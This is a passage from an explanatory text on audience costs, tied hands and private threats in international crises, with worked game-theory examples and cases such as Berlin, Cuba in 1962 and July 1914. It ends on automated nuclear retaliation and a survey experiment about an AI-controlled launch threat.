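The Kurizaki and Whang slides use 93 crises from 1919 to 1939, along with 2,094 cases in which a state could have challenged another but didn't.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| No challenge | 2,094 |
| Target gave way | 44 |
| Target resisted and challenger backed down | 12 |
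| Target resisted and challenger stood firm | 37 |

Nearly half of the challenges succeeded without a fight. If leaders could back down without penalty, they would have little to lose by making a challenge, and we would expect many more challenges. Their scarcity is therefore evidence that leaders feared what would happen if they met resistance, which is how the method can detect costs that leaders avoided. But most states don't threaten each other simply because they have nothing to fight about, so this inference is also the weakest part of the method. The game allows for this only roughly, through features of each pair of states such as alliances and borders, and some lack of interest may be counted as fear of retreat in the estimate.

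In the slides, the estimated audience cost is close to zero for the most autocratic states, at least where both states are young, and rises steadily with the level of democracy. The published article, *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015), also found that democratic leaders face larger audience costs than leaders of other regimes, who still face some. It found that targets are more likely to give way when the challenger's costs are larger.

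However, the same estimates imply that war is also worse for democratic leaders. From the least to the most democratic end of the 21-point democracy scale, backing down becomes worse by about 8.2 units and fighting by about 7.3. Most of the extra penalty for backing down therefore does nothing to make an elected leader prefer war. It mainly discourages her from making a challenge unless she wants the prize badly, which is similar to Schultz's idea that democracies choose their threats more carefully.

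### Which countries have high audience costs

Kurizaki and Whang assumed that audience costs depend on democracy and estimated how strongly. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, instead estimates a separate cost for each country without using information about which countries are democracies. The data are monthly records of 179 pairs of countries from 1993 to 2007. In the model, both countries in a pair choose peaceful, threatening or warlike behavior each month, and a country suffers its audience cost if it de-escalates during a dispute while its opponent does not. The estimates depend mostly on how often a country starts disputes and how often it is the first to back down.

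The ten countries with the largest estimated audience costs are mostly democracies, and democracies have larger costs on average than other states. But many less democratic countries, such as Belarus, also have substantial costs, and the rank correlation between a country's democracy score and its audience cost is only 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match. Democracy is therefore a poor stand-in for audience costs, although most early studies used it as one.

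| Group of countries | Average audience cost (model units) |
|---|---|
| Not strongly autocratic, no rival, directly elected executive | 17 |
| Not strongly autocratic, no rival, no direct election, free press | 17 |
| Not strongly autocratic, with a rival | 14 |
| Strongly autocratic, with legal rules for removing the leader | 12 |
| Not strongly autocratic, no rival, no direct election, no free press | 11 |
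| Strongly autocratic, without such rules | 8 |

Leaders of democracies with a long-standing rival, such as South Korea, Israel and India, have lower audience costs than other democratic leaders. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters under constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war. If so, the democratic advantage in credibility is smallest in the rivalries where threats are most common.

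The estimates are also consistent with Weeks's argument that personalist rulers have lower audience costs than democratic leaders. Turkmenistan fits her argument badly, because its estimated cost is high even though its president for most of the period, Saparmurat Niyazov, was a textbook personalist ruler. But the estimate covers any loss from being the first to calm down, including a loss of security, so it may reflect something other than punishment at home.

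### Whether higher costs make war more likely

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then used the fitted game to calculate what would happen if a country's audience costs rose.

| Effect of raising one country's audience costs | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| That country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| That country starts disputes more often | 81% |
| Its opponent starts disputes less often | 84% |
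| Peace becomes more likely in the long run | 65% |

When a country's audience costs rise, it becomes bolder and its opponent becomes more cautious. In most cases, the opponent's caution has the larger effect. If both countries' audience costs rise, peace becomes more likely in 80% of pairs. For North and South Korea, an increase of about two units on each side raises the chance of peace by about 8 percentage points.

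Higher audience costs can also make peace less likely. Between Israel and Lebanon, a one-unit rise in Israel's costs makes peace about 2 percentage points more likely, but the same rise in Lebanon's makes it about 10 points less likely. Both sides would start fewer disputes, but those disputes would last longer. These figures come from the fitted game and hold only if it describes how the two governments decide.

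## Threats made in secret

A private threat doesn't tie a leader's hands at home, so leaders who mean their threats should make them in public. Yet governments often deliver serious warnings through ambassadors, private letters and intermediaries. Slantchev's explanation, that leaders want to stay free to retreat, shows why a leader might prefer to make a threat privately, but not why a target would give way to a warning that doesn't bind the leader.

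### Sparing the target

*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) models a crisis in which the target has a domestic audience too. A public threat makes it harder for the threatener to back down, but also harder for the target to give way, because its own people would see their leader yield to a foreign demand. A private threat is less believable, but the target can comply with it more easily.

The dispute over the dam can serve as a simplified version, with some new invented figures.

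1. Marland's prime minister threatens to close the port, either in private or in a televised vow.
2. Upland gives up the dam or goes on building.
3. If Upland builds, Marland closes the port or backs down.

The dam is worth $100 million to Upland. Closing the port would cost Upland $150 million in grain sales and stop the dam anyway. Upland thinks there is an even chance that Marland's prime minister is resolved. After a private threat, she would close the port only if she were resolved. After the vow, she would close it either way, because breaking the vow would cost her the equivalent of $250 million. But Upland's president would then lose support at home if he gave way, while his voters would forgive him if he resisted and lost.

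| | Private threat | Public vow, mild humiliation for yielding | Public vow, severe humiliation for yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the port closes if Upland builds | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Upland's expected result from building | −$25 million | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| Upland's result from giving way | 0 | −$80 million | −$200 million |
| What Upland does | Gives way | Gives way | Builds, and the port closes |

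The private threat is half as credible as the public vow, but it works just as well when the humiliation is mild and better when it is severe. In the severe case, making the threat publicly leads to a closure that costs Marland $300 million and that a private threat would have avoided.

Upland learns nothing about Marland's resolve from the private threat, since an unresolved prime minister would make the same one. Fearon's argument that costless talk conveys nothing still holds. Upland gives way anyway because it already thought a closure fairly likely and can now avoid one without embarrassment. Kurizaki says that secrecy works despite its "informational inefficacy."

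In this example, a private threat works if Upland sees at least a 40% chance that Marland is resolved, and a public one works if yielding in public would hurt Upland's president less than the closure would. If Upland put the chance of resolve at 30%, it would ignore a private threat, and the prime minister would have to go public. Secrecy therefore suits a threatener who already has some credibility and faces a target whose public is easily roused. Neither method works when the target doubts the threat and yielding in public would hurt its leader more than the threatened action would. The 40% threshold would fall if a closure hurt Upland more or the dam mattered less.

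Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada, whose foreign relations Britain still managed. In 1903 the two sides submitted it to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and one British judge. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that if the tribunal deadlocked, he would ask Congress for authority to draw the line himself. The British judge then voted with the Americans on the main points. Canadians were outraged, but the British government could call the result a legal ruling, which would have been much harder after a public ultimatum. The judge maintained that he had followed the evidence, so the private threat may not have decided the outcome.

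Leaders can also choose a level of publicity between a private message and a televised vow. In Wu's (2017) dissertation, *Bargaining in Public*, leaders adjust how public a threat is and therefore how much punishment they risk. The dissertation concludes that moderately accountable leaders signal their public's resolve by raising publicity, while highly accountable leaders do so by lowering it. This makes sense if full publicity would bind a highly accountable leader whatever her voters wanted. Upland would learn little from a vow that every prime minister would have to keep, and more from a quieter one that only some would risk. The dissertation adds that if leaders tend to publicize every crisis, dovish citizens may pretend to support war, which would make public enthusiasm a less reliable guide for the target.

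### Other reasons to believe a private threat

In the example, Upland's estimate of even odds came entirely from what it knew beforehand. But a private threat can also carry a cost unrelated to voters, and that cost can raise the target's estimate.

**Damage to the relationship.** A government that receives a threat may decide that the threatener is hostile, and arm itself, find new allies or stop cooperating on other matters. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that this danger discourages less resolved states from making threats, so even a secret threat conveys information. Suppose any threat would lead Upland to send some of its grain through another country, costing Marland $150 million over the following years. An unresolved government in Marland would lose $50 million on balance even if it won the river, while a resolved one would still be $50 million ahead if it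 had to close the port. Upland could therefore take a secret threat as proof of resolve.

Marland would bear this loss whether it later closed the port or backed down, so it is closer to a sunk cost than to tied hands. The mechanism also depends on the two states having a relationship worth protecting. States that already expect the worst of each other and trade very little have less to lose by threatening, so their private threats should reveal less.

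**A reputation for honest bargaining.** In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that a state has reason not to bluff because it will need others to believe it later. This reputation is at stake even when a threat is secret, because the target knows whether the threatener kept its word. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) lists it among several ways private talks can affect what adversaries believe. Reputation matters most between governments that expect to deal with each other again, the exception Fearon allowed in his argument about cheap talk.

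A private threat may leak. If there is a 20% chance that Marland's voters would learn of a broken threat, and breaking it would then cost the prime minister $250 million, her expected loss from retreating is $50 million. That is too little to make an unresolved prime minister close the port, which would cost her $200 million, but it may still stop her from bluffing. A successful bluff would gain her $100 million, so she would bluff only if she thought Upland was at least one-third likely to give way.

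Upland's president would often decide whether to leak the threat, and his choice would depend on how the dispute ended. If he gave way, he would want the threat to stay secret. If he called the threatener's bluff and won, he might want to boast about it. The threat is therefore most likely to come out when exposure would hurt the threatener. A leak before Upland had decided would be more dangerous, because both leaders would suddenly face their audiences with the dispute still open.

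**Covert action that the other side can see.** Governments can also take covert action that an adversary's intelligence service notices but the public does not. The political scientists Keren Yarhi-Milo and Austin Carson argued in 2017 that such action can credibly show resolve because it uses up money, equipment and sometimes lives, and risks a clash with the adversary and, if the press finds out, a scandal at home.

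During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American officials knew and mostly kept quiet. Carson argues that both governments kept the secret because they feared public pressure to widen the war. The pilots showed that the Soviet Union would accept losses to defend its ally, and the secrecy let both sides hold back. But it also limited what the pilots could prove, because a government willing to fight only in disguise shows that it wants to avoid an open war.

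### Public and private words in the Berlin crisis

These arguments explain how a private threat could be credible, but they don't show whether officials in a real crisis pay more attention to adversaries' private statements or their public ones. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) studies this question in the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, using more than 18,000 declassified documents.

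The American, British and French sectors of Berlin were an enclave more than 100 miles inside East Germany. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the three Western powers six months to leave. He dropped the deadline, issued a second ultimatum in June 1961, and dropped that too. Western traffic was harassed during this period, and East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961.

| What the study measured | Records it used |
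|---|---|
| Soviet and East German actions | *New York Times* reports of hostile military acts |
| Private statements | Classified cables to the State Department, mainly from American diplomats in Bonn, Moscow and Berlin |
| Public statements | Soviet broadcasts and press releases that an American intelligence service collected and translated |
| American judgments of Soviet resolve | White House papers from the Eisenhower and Kennedy libraries |

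An April 2018 draft of the article explains the method. The researchers first read a sample of the documents and marked whether each showed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They counted threats to cut off Western access to the city, as well as explicit or implied threats of armed conflict. Independent codings of the sample agreed 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the collection. A computer model then learned which words were associated with the human judgments and scored the remaining documents in 300-word passages. The researchers used these scores to build weekly measures and see which kinds of signal were associated with greater concern in the White House.

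Katagiri and Min found that actions had the most influence on the White House, followed by private statements and then public ones, though neither kind of statement made much difference compared with actions. The theory of tied hands implies a different order, in which public statements matter most and private statements least.

Their explanation is noise, the irrelevant or misleading information that surrounds a signal. The intelligence service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone, which addressed East Germans, Soviet citizens and foreign communists as well as Washington. Officials had little time for any of it. Of the 172 meetings that the National Security Council held between 1958 and Kennedy's death, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. Min writes in a shorter account of the research that private statements are infrequent, precise and directed at one audience.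 When Khrushchev opened a private correspondence with him in the autumn of 1961, Kennedy similarly wrote that the letters could be free of Cold War polemics because each man was writing only to the other.

The Berlin evidence is a better argument against relying on public talk in general than against audience costs. Most of the 10,700 items were routine propaganda, and a few real ultimatums could have impressed the White House even if the average broadcast did not. Khrushchev also faced no voters and had let public deadlines pass before, so his public statements may have been less credible than a clear vow by an elected leader. A study of how Moscow read American statements would test audience costs more directly.

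The link between private statements and White House opinion may also have a bureaucratic explanation. White House staff worked from diplomatic cables, so a threat in a cable could turn up in a White House paper because someone had summarized it. The high ranking of actions is also hard to interpret. Of the 91 hostile acts counted in the draft, 81 were stoppages or detentions of military convoys and transports. Stopping a convoy interfered with access to Berlin, which was what the Americans feared, so it was partly a signal and partly the thing threatened.

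Actions can be noisy too, as one of Katagiri and Min's own examples shows. In October 1973 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, said publicly that the Soviet Union would act alone to impose a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt if the United States would not join in. He did not intend to fight and expected the Americans to see through his rhetoric, but the Nixon administration raised the alert level of American forces worldwide. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract the American public from the Watergate scandal. The two governments settled the matter through private messages.

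*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which Takei varied the features of a crisis at random. Public threats were slightly more persuasive than private ones, and their effect depended on domestic conditions in the threatening country, such as how hawkish its people were and how unpopular its leader was. Takei takes this dependence as evidence that audience costs produce the advantage of public threats.

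Takei's result and the Berlin result are compatible. Takei's respondents knew that a threat had been made and whether it was public, while White House officials had to pick threats out of thousands of broadcasts. Publicity may make a threat slightly more credible once everyone has noticed it, but that advantage can easily disappear when there are many other public statements to sort through. Neither study measures how much harder publicity makes it for the target to yield, which is central to Kurizaki's argument. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the target's citizens how they would judge their leader for yielding to a private demand and to a public one.

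### The missiles in Turkey

Kennedy's public demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba only partly explains how the crisis of October 1962 ended. The United States had 15 nuclear missiles in Turkey that could reach Soviet territory, and on October 27 Khrushchev publicly proposed trading them for the missiles in Cuba. Kennedy thought many people would find the trade reasonable. But most of his advisers warned that a public trade would look like selling out an ally under pressure, and Turkey's government objected.

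That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone. By his own account, he threatened that the United States would remove the missiles in Cuba itself if the Soviet Union did not commit by the next day to removing them. He also offered to have the American missiles in Turkey gone within four or five months, though the United States would not announce this as part of a deal. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later wrote that the Soviets understood the assurance would be void if they mentioned it in public. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

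In the Cuban missile crisis, secrecy protected Kennedy, who made the threat, rather than Khrushchev, its target. Kennedy had publicly demanded that the missiles go, and many Americans would have seen a concession in return for their removal as a partial retreat. The private channel let him make one without the political damage. Khrushchev had to withdraw publicly, and the only concession he could point to was Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. According to Katagiri and Min, the retreat permanently weakened his influence and reduced Soviet leverage over Berlin.

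Khrushchev also had to trust a promise that Kennedy could deny having made. Yarhi-Milo argued in 2013 that secret assurances can be believable because the other side can expose a leader who breaks them. If Kennedy had broken his word, Khrushchev could have revealed the bargain and embarrassed him before Congress and NATO. The Kennedys knew this, and when Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that set out the understanding on Turkey, Robert Kennedy returned it, saying that such a document might surface one day and ruin his political career.

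Returning the letter made it harder for Khrushchev to hold Kennedy to the promise, because an accusation without documents would have been easy to dismiss. The promise was probably also credible because the missiles were obsolete and Kennedy had wanted them out of Turkey before the crisis began. Removing them did little to weaken the United States militarily, and the last of them left in April 1963.

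Historians disagree about how much the concession contributed to the settlement. In the letter that Robert Kennedy returned, Khrushchev wrote that he had offered his terms in view of the agreement on Turkey. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw the missiles when Dobrynin's report of the meeting reached him. If they are right, the private offer made the settlement easier to accept but did not produce it.

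President Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, admitted in 1989 that he had edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir to hide how explicit the secret promise was. For more than two decades, most Americans believed that the president had stood firm and his opponent had given way. Other crises may have involved similar secret bargains. If so, a researcher who counts successful threats from the public record would credit the threats with results that private concessions helped to bring about.

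## When tied hands lead to war

Kennedy could offer to remove the missiles from Turkey because nothing he had said in public ruled it out. A threatener that has tied its hands tightly can't make that kind of concession. This doesn't matter if the target gives way. If the target resists, the threatener will fight, even if it would rather have given up what it was defending.

### A threat that some targets ignore

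The island game has not yet produced this outcome, because 60% of targets would challenge any threatener and an unresolved threatener preferred to give up the island. Now suppose the island is worth between 0 and 1.5 to the target, instead of between 0 and 2.5, and everything else stays the same. A threatener that is sure to fight still deters every target that values the island at less than 1, which is now two-thirds of all targets.

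War is worth −1.02 to an unresolved threatener. If breaking a vow would leave it worse off by 1.02 or more, it will fight when challenged. The vow gives it a two-thirds chance of keeping an island worth 0.8 and a one-third chance of a war in which it loses 1.02. On average, that is worth 0.53 − 0.34 = 0.19. If it stayed quiet, it would lose the island and end up with 0, so it makes the vow. Against the more eager targets, the same vow would have been worth −0.29.

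Resolved and unresolved threateners now both make the vow, so the target learns nothing from it about the threatener's resolve. The threat is still credible because either type will fight.

| Even odds of resolve | No signal | Sunk cost of 0.53 | Penalty of 1.02 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets deterred by a threatener that uses the signal | 19% | 67% | 67% |
| Resolved threatener's payoff | 0.81 | 1.57 | 2.10 |
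| Unresolved threatener's payoff | 0.15 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Threatener's average payoff | 0.48 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Target's average payoff | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Risk of war | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The threatener does much better by tying its hands than by sinking costs, but the risk of war is twice as high. Out of 100 crises, tying hands leads to about 33 wars. In half of them, an unresolved threatener is fighting for an island that it would have handed over without the vow. Fearon described this danger of tying hands in 1997. Bluffing also causes extra wars when penalties are small, but those happen because targets doubt the threat. Here every target believes the threat, and some challenge anyway.

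Making the targets less eager for the island also makes war slightly more likely when threateners tie their hands. The risk rises from 0.30 to 0.33 because an unresolved threatener now finds it worthwhile to tie its hands. When threateners sink costs instead, the risk falls from 0.30 to 0.17.

Tying hands looks even worse when few threateners are resolved. Everyone who makes the vow fights, so the risk of war stays at one in three whatever the share of resolved threateners. If only 20% were resolved, the risk would be 19% with no signal and 7% with sunk costs. In this example, tying hands carries a higher risk of war than sending no signal when fewer than about 38% of threateners are resolved.

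### What the threatener gains and the target loses

Most of the threatener's advantage from tying its hands comes from the target's losses. With sunk costs, the target takes the island whenever the threatener is unresolved, and its average payoff is 0.39. With tied hands, its average payoff is 0.03.

The two sides' payoffs add up to about 1.18 with either signal, so in this example tying hands leaves them about as well off overall as sinking costs does. The extra wars destroy value, but a resolved threatener no longer has to spend 0.53 to prove its resolve, and this saving almost exactly offsets the loss.

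A small change in the numbers upsets this balance. Suppose the island is worth 0.6 to an unresolved threatener instead of 0.8. The penalty must now be at least 1.14 to lock the threatener in, and the vow is still just worth making, with an expected payoff of 0.02. The threatener's average payoff is 1.06 with tied hands and 0.85 with sunk costs, so it will still choose to tie its hands. But the target loses 0.36 from that choice while the threatener gains only 0.21, so the two sides' total payoff falls from 1.24 to 1.09.

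The game probably understates the danger in one respect, because it treats a leader and her country as a single party. If a prime minister feels only half of what her country would lose in a war, a penalty half as large would be enough to make her fight rather than back down. The rest of the loss would fall on people who had no part in making the vow.

### When both sides bind themselves

In the island game, only the threatener can make a vow. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), in *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, modeled talks in which either negotiator can first publicly promise people at home what she will bring back. In their model, this promise gives a negotiator leverage if breaking it would hurt her politically. If both negotiators would suffer about equally, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for herself and both end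 up worse off.

Suppose Marland and Upland are dividing river water worth 100 points, and each would end up with 30 if the talks failed. Either leader would therefore accept any share above 30. If they always settle halfway between the least Marland would accept (30) and the most Upland would concede (70), each gets 50.

Before the talks, Marland's prime minister can promise her voters 54 points, and she will lose half a point of support for every point she falls short. She would then refuse any share below 38, because 38 points of water is 16 short of her promise and would lose her 8 points of support, leaving only 30. Halfway between 38 and 70 is 54, so she gets what she promised. Upland's president can make the same promise to his own voters. Each cell gives Marland's result and then Upland's.

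| | Upland stays quiet | Upland promises 54 |
|---|---|---|
| **Marland stays quiet** | 50, 50 | 46, 54 |
| **Marland promises 54** | 54, 46 | 48, 48 |

Each leader does better by making the promise, whether or not the other makes it. If both make it, they divide the water evenly, as they would have without the promises, and each must explain a broken promise.

Harsher penalties can prevent a deal. Suppose each leader promises to get 60 points and would lose 40 for accepting less. No division gives both of them 60, and a leader who took a smaller share would end up with less than 20, so she would rather let the talks fail and get 30. Both then get 30, which is 40 points fewer in total than a deal would have given them to divide. If the president would lose only 5 points for breaking his promise, he would accept 35 or more, and a deal would be possible again, with Marland getting at least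 60.

With these harsher penalties, a leader who learns that her rival has already made the promise does better to stay quiet and accept the 35 it leaves her. Each leader therefore has a reason to speak first. The talks are most likely to fail when both speak at about the same time, as with Schelling's two bargainers who negotiate by letter. If the leaders begin in private, each can at least find out what the other needs before either makes a promise.

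No one in this example is mistaken about anything. In *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009), Tarar and Leventoğlu made the same point about crises between states, showing that public commitments give leverage even when neither side has private information and there is nothing to signal. In their later work on limited audience costs, this leverage could reduce the risk of war by leading the target to offer more, but a target that has made its own vow can't easily do that.

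### Reiter's case that governments avoid the trap

Governments can see these dangers too. *Untied Hands* (2025) develops at book length Reiter's argument that leaders keep their hands free to stay out of the wrong war. He thinks leaders avoid tying their hands partly because some forms of it would work, and that they bind themselves only in unusual circumstances and as loosely as they can.

His evidence comes from the period since 1945 and covers several ways in which a state might bind itself.

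- **Risky military moves.** Schelling thought that a state could make a threat believable by creating a risk that a crisis would get out of hand, a tactic known as brinkmanship. Reiter finds that crises almost never turn into wars that neither side wanted. He also searched two data sets of attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states for any that succeeded through brinkmanship, and found only the Cuban missile crisis, which he counts as a partial exception.
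- **Alliances.** Every alliance treaty signed since 1945 contains wording that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. The treaty that created NATO, for example, obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked.
- **Apparent madness.** A leader who seemed irrational might make a suicidal threat believable. Reiter concludes that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried this and failed.

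The evidence on alliances is most relevant to lock-in. Leaders who wanted to bind themselves could have signed stricter treaties, but they didn't. The evidence on unwanted wars is less relevant than it looks. A war that starts by accident is different from one that a leader knowingly chooses because her own vow has made retreat worse, as the prime minister does in the island game.

Reiter also points to recent crises that stayed limited. In 2025, fighting between India and Pakistan stopped well short of a full war. When Iran attacked an American base that year, it chose one it knew had missile defenses, and the United States limited its strikes on Iran. He concludes that crises don't escalate when the parties don't want them to and can prevent it. But the main evidence that the parties did not want a wider war is that none happened, so the explanation is hard to test. A run of crises that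 end safely also can't rule out a small risk in each. If every crisis carried a 2% chance of an unwanted war, fifty in a row would still pass without one about 36% of the time.

Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, a political scientist at the University of Essex and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, finds the book a forceful reminder that even a theory that sounds compelling has to be checked against data. He considers it a warning sign that clear cases of leaders punished for backing down are so hard to find.

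### Why the model and the record disagree

In the island game, an unresolved threatener ties its hands because it expects to gain 0.19. If Reiter is right, real leaders in that position usually don't. The size of the possible loss could explain why. Suppose that the threatener would lose 100 in a war instead of 1.5, as it might in a nuclear war, and that 99% of targets would give way to a binding threat. The threat would bring an average gain of 0.79 from the targets that gave way and an average loss of 1.00 from the 1% that didn't, so a threatener that understood this would stay quiet. The model's predictions therefore match Reiter's view of nuclear crises and differ from it mainly for smaller ones.

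Flexibility also has no value in the game, because the threatener learns nothing after making its vow. Snyder and Borghard pointed out that real leaders learn during a crisis.

Both points are consistent with the logic of tying hands, but they suggest that leaders will want to tie their hands less often than the theory implies. They also suggest that Fearon's advice to prefer tying hands to sinking costs best suits disputes in which a war would be bearable and most targets can be deterred.

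Reiter's method has its own weakness, because a treaty's wording shows what a government is legally free to do, but not whether allies and voters would punish it for abandoning a partner when the text allows it. The American war in Vietnam, which Reiter treats as an exception, shows how much a government's legal obligations can differ from the political pressure it faces.

### Johnson and the Manila Pact

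The Manila Pact of 1954 created an alliance to defend Southeast Asia, and its protection extended to South Vietnam. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson believed the pact bound the United States to defend South Vietnam, and in 1965 he sent American combat troops there.

According to *Untied Hands*, the pact was flexible by design. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Nixon and Ford all used its wording to stay out of conflicts involving Laos, Pakistan or South Vietnam. Johnson used it to stay out of the war between India and Pakistan in 1965, the year he escalated in Vietnam. Reiter calls it an irony of the Vietnam War that Johnson knew the pact gave him a way out and chose not to take it.

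The treaty alone can't have forced Johnson to fight, since other presidents faced the same text and stayed out. He may still have been trapped politically. Three presidents had publicly supported South Vietnam, and Johnson feared that Americans would blame him for losing it, as they had blamed Truman when the Communists won in China. However, much of that blame would have been for the loss itself, and such blame is not an audience cost. Johnson's own most prominent statements were also against sending troops. During the 1964 election campaign he told voters that he would not send American boys to do the fighting that Asian boys should do for themselves. He broke that promise after winning by a landslide.

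Johnson probably felt that he had no acceptable way to retreat, so the case for entrapment is reasonable. But he seems to have felt this way because of the reaction he expected to a Communist victory and his own belief that the United States had to resist one. It is much harder to show that a public threat made the difference.

### July 1914

The First World War is the best-known example of governments supposedly dragged into war by their own preparations. On June 28, 1914, a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. Austria-Hungary got Germany to promise its support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on July 23 and declared war on it five days later. Russia mobilized in support of Serbia. Germany then declared war on Russia and on Russia's ally France, and Britain entered on August 4, after German troops invaded Belgium.

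Mobilization tied governments' hands in this crisis much as Slantchev describes, by changing what each side could expect from a war. An army that mobilized late would fight at a disadvantage, so each government's preparations made waiting more dangerous for the others. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia agreed to general mobilization on July 29, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and approved it again the next day after his advisers warned that further delay would leave Russia exposed.

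Germany had even less time to wait, because its war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, which meant crossing Luxembourg and Belgium almost immediately. On August 1, Wilhelm briefly believed Britain might keep France out of the war, so he wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it could not be done. The historian A. J. P. Taylor later blamed the outbreak of the war on railway timetables.

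These events show that the governments had little time and few military options, but not that any of them would otherwise have chosen peace, as entrapment requires.

- Austria-Hungary wrote its ultimatum expecting Serbia to reject it. Its leaders wanted a war with Serbia, so the ultimatum did not trap them in one.
- German leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary although they knew that Russia might intervene. Some historians, most famously Fritz Fischer, argue that they welcomed a war before Russia grew stronger. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did have second thoughts and on the night of July 29 pressed Vienna to stop at Belgrade and negotiate, but he gave up within about a day.
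- Russia could have kept its mobilized army behind its own border while talks went on, and it offered to do so. Nicholas had also shown that he could cancel the order.

Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that the leaders of 1914 understood that mobilization would probably mean war and ordered it deliberately. The evidence supports him on most of the governments. Nicholas II comes closest to a leader trapped by events, since he tried to stop mobilization and his advisers persuaded him that stopping was too dangerous. But he worried more about other states' military preparations than about breaking any commitment he had made.

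Public threats played a smaller part than military ones. Germany's promise to Austria-Hungary was private, and so was the Russian foreign minister's warning of July 21, which Berlin dismissed as bluster. Britain had made no clear commitment to fight, and German leaders kept hoping it would stay neutral. Some people therefore draw the opposite lesson from 1914, that a government with its hands firmly tied might have prevented the war.

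The evidence shows at most that mobilization left little time for diplomacy and that Germany's plan turned a war in eastern Europe into a general one. Reiter leaves the years before 1945 out of his study because governments then lacked the aerial reconnaissance and fast communications that have since made unintended escalation less likely. In July 1914, Russia's generals had to guess how far Germany's preparations had gone.

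## Handing the threat to a machine

Nicholas II was able to cancel Russia's mobilization on the evening of July 29, 1914, because the army still obeyed him. A leader can give up that power by building a machine that carries out the threat whenever a stated event occurs. Marland's law for closing the port automatically relied on the same principle. If nobody can override the machine, the target needs to judge only whether it works, and not how badly the threatener wants the prize.

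### Why a machine ties hands

A vow only makes retreat more painful, but an automatic system takes the choice away, as burning the bridge did for Schelling's army.

Automating a threat matters most when the threat is nuclear, because carrying it out could destroy the threatener. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, point out that a leader can also issue public warnings, put forces on high alert or let lower-ranking officers launch. All of these still leave the decision to use the weapon to a person, who may refuse. A computer launches when its condition is met, however bad the consequences, unless its programmers made it check them. Reiter called this perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands. The automated spending rule that Sawada and colleagues suggested relies on the same property, with much less at stake.

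In the island game, a machine has the same effect as a penalty large enough to lock the threatener in. Unlike a vow, a machine could also start a war when nobody has challenged.

### Dead Hand

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if an American first strike killed its leaders. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

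1. The Soviet authorities activated the system.
2. A network of sensors monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.
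5. Rockets carrying radio equipment would then send the launch order to commanders in the field.

Dead Hand addressed the risk that Soviet leaders would be killed before they could order retaliation, whereas tying hands addresses the risk that leaders will be unwilling to carry out a threat. The official in the bunker could still have refused to launch, but he would have known that a nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil and that his superiors were not answering. He would therefore have had much less reason to hold back than a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war over territory.

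A device cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists, just as the house buyer's bet was useless if the seller never heard of it. In the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, American bombers set out before the Soviet Union has announced its doomsday machine, so the machine can only make the disaster worse. The real Soviet Union did not announce Dead Hand either, and detailed accounts reached the Western public only in the early 1990s. A secret system can still influence its owner, because leaders who trust it to retaliate lose less by waiting and so have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

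### An invented invasion of Estonia

No government is known to have used an automated launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

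In one version, Putin would make the final decision on whether to launch. In the other, he announces that artificial intelligence systems will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

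Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of a mistaken launch if NATO did not. They also said whether Britain should join in crossing the line. The second and third studies left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
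|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
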